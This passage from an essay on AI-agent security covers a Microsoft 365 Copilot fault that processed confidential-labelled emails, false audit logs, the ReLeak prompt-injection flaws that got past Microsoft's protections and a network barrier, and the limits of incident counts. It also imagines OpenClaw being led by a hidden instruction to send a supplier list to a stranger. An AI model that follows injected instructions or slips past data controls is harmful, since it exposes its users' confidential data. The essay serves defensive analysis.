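Local repair can still leave a flaw open for less time. In an invented example, an open-source project corrects a flaw within a week, and users take two months on average to install the correction. The average copy is vulnerable for about 67 days after the project learns of the flaw, compared with roughly 120 days for EchoLeak. But attackers can read about the open-source flaw for most of that time, while EchoLeak stayed secret until Microsoft had finished the repair. People who run their own copies can, however, stop them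 the day they hear of a problem, whereas Microsoft's customers usually hear only after the repair.

An attack on OpenClaw may also reach fewer people. One owner connects it to email and another only to a calendar, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next. Geer and colleagues wanted this diversity, but here it comes from thousands of people configuring software by themselves, and many will do it badly.

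### When the safeguard fails

A company can prepare for a flaw in an agent by tightening permissions, keeping logs and labelling its sensitive files. These measures help less if the safeguard itself is faulty.

The clearest case was a fault in Copilot Chat that Microsoft identified on 21 January 2026. It made Copilot ignore customers' rules against processing emails labelled confidential if they were in Sent Items or Drafts folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reported that Microsoft blamed a code issue and corrected it with a configuration update for customers worldwide.

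A fix for the Office bug began to reach customers in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The press reported the bug on 18 February, four weeks after Microsoft identified it. CPO Magazine warned that the bug might have affected confidential emails from before 20 February, and that it was unclear when the bug began.

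Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", which is an important limit. If the payroll manager had drafted a confidential email about redundancies, Copilot might have summarised it for the payroll manager but not for the clerk. McMahon reports in *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* that a notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, and that the NHS said no patient information had been exposed.

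But some companies use labels to keep text away from AI altogether, perhaps because they have promised a client that no AI system will process it. For them, the processing itself broke the rule, regardless of who read the summary.

The fault removed protection only from customers who had set it up. A company that had spent months on labels and rules found that they didn't work for two folders. Careful configuration therefore makes a bundled agent safer only while the vendor's control works as described on its settings page.

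Customers also had little chance of noticing the failure. A summary of a confidential draft looks like any other summary, and the draft's author may not remember that Copilot should have refused. Microsoft has since announced a standard message that tells users when a policy has kept Copilot from using some content. If no message appears, users still can't tell whether Copilot found nothing confidential or the rule failed.

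An administrator can test the rule by having someone ask Copilot once a week about a harmless email that carries the confidential label and contains an unusual made-up name. If Copilot repeats the name, the rule isn't working. The test email needs copies in several folders, since a copy in the inbox alone wouldn't have revealed this fault.

Audit logs can fail too. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs. A false log may be worse than a missing one, because an investigator who finds a gap knows to look elsewhere.

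The ReLeak flaws belong to both categories. Copilot followed an outsider's instructions, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection didn't block any of the three attacks. AIAIAI.FYI noted that in one of them, a documented barrier between Copilot's code tool and the internet also failed. Any customer who believed Microsoft's description of that barrier overestimated how well their own data was protected.

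The argument against monoculture is stronger for safeguards than for agents, because a second, separately built safeguard gives attackers another obstacle, while a second agent gives them another way in. A company could use Microsoft's labels to control Copilot and also keep its most sensitive documents in a system that Copilot can't reach. A second monitoring product may help less, because the company may not be able to see what happens inside a vendor's cloud. In the ShadowLeak case, the data could have gone out from OpenAI's computers without showing up in the employer's own monitoring.

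Two experts in McMahon's article recommended more caution from the start. Alan Woodward, a cyber-security professor at the University of Surrey, wanted such tools to be private by default and opt-in only. Fewer companies would then have been using the feature when the fault occurred, although the fault itself would not have been prevented. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, said organisations would normally switch off a feature and wait until their controls had caught up, but the hype around AI made this almost impossible.

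### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

Flaws that become public are a poor sample of all flaws, so Microsoft 365 Copilot's appearance in four of the five cases in the table doesn't show that bundled agents are more dangerous.

Vendors decide much of what the public learns about flaws in their products. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed three critical Copilot flaws that it had already repaired in its cloud. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) linked the disclosure to Microsoft's policy of publishing cloud flaws even when customers don't need to do anything. This is good practice, but it makes Copilot look worse than a product whose maker repairs flaws without disclosing them. However, Microsoft didn't say how many customers the confidential-email fault had affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*.

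Researchers have more reason to study popular products. A flaw in Copilot matters to thousands of companies, and the news coverage advertises the firm that found it. The Aim team that discovered EchoLeak found ReLeak after Cato had bought Aim. Varonis described its own discovery in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026). Cato and Varonis both sell security products, so they benefit from alarming findings, though Microsoft's repairs confirm that the flaws were real. An obscure agent could have twice as many flaws that remain unknown because nobody has looked for them.

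The attention also makes the popular product safer. Researchers found these Copilot flaws, and Microsoft repaired them, apparently before any criminal used them. A flaw in a little-known agent may go unrepaired until a criminal finds it. A long list of repaired flaws could therefore mean a product is badly built, many people are checking it, or both.

People who count incidents don't agree on what to include, either, and ReLeak could count as one incident or three. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). According to the AI-generated summary in another entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), the fault "led to privacy breaches", although Microsoft maintains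 that nobody saw anything they weren't entitled to see.

Severity scores don't settle this question. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

A finding of "no known exploitation" also depends on who has looked. For a flaw in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft has the best records and the most to lose from finding victims. Its statements may well be accurate, and they fit what the researchers reported. But in the 2023 theft of email from Exchange Online, a customer noticed the intruders before Microsoft did.

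Unsanctioned agents leave the fewest records. If a hidden instruction made the clerk's copy of OpenClaw send a supplier list to a stranger, Microsoft would have no reason to investigate and the company might not know the agent existed. The clerk might not notice either, and would have good reasons to keep quiet if they did.
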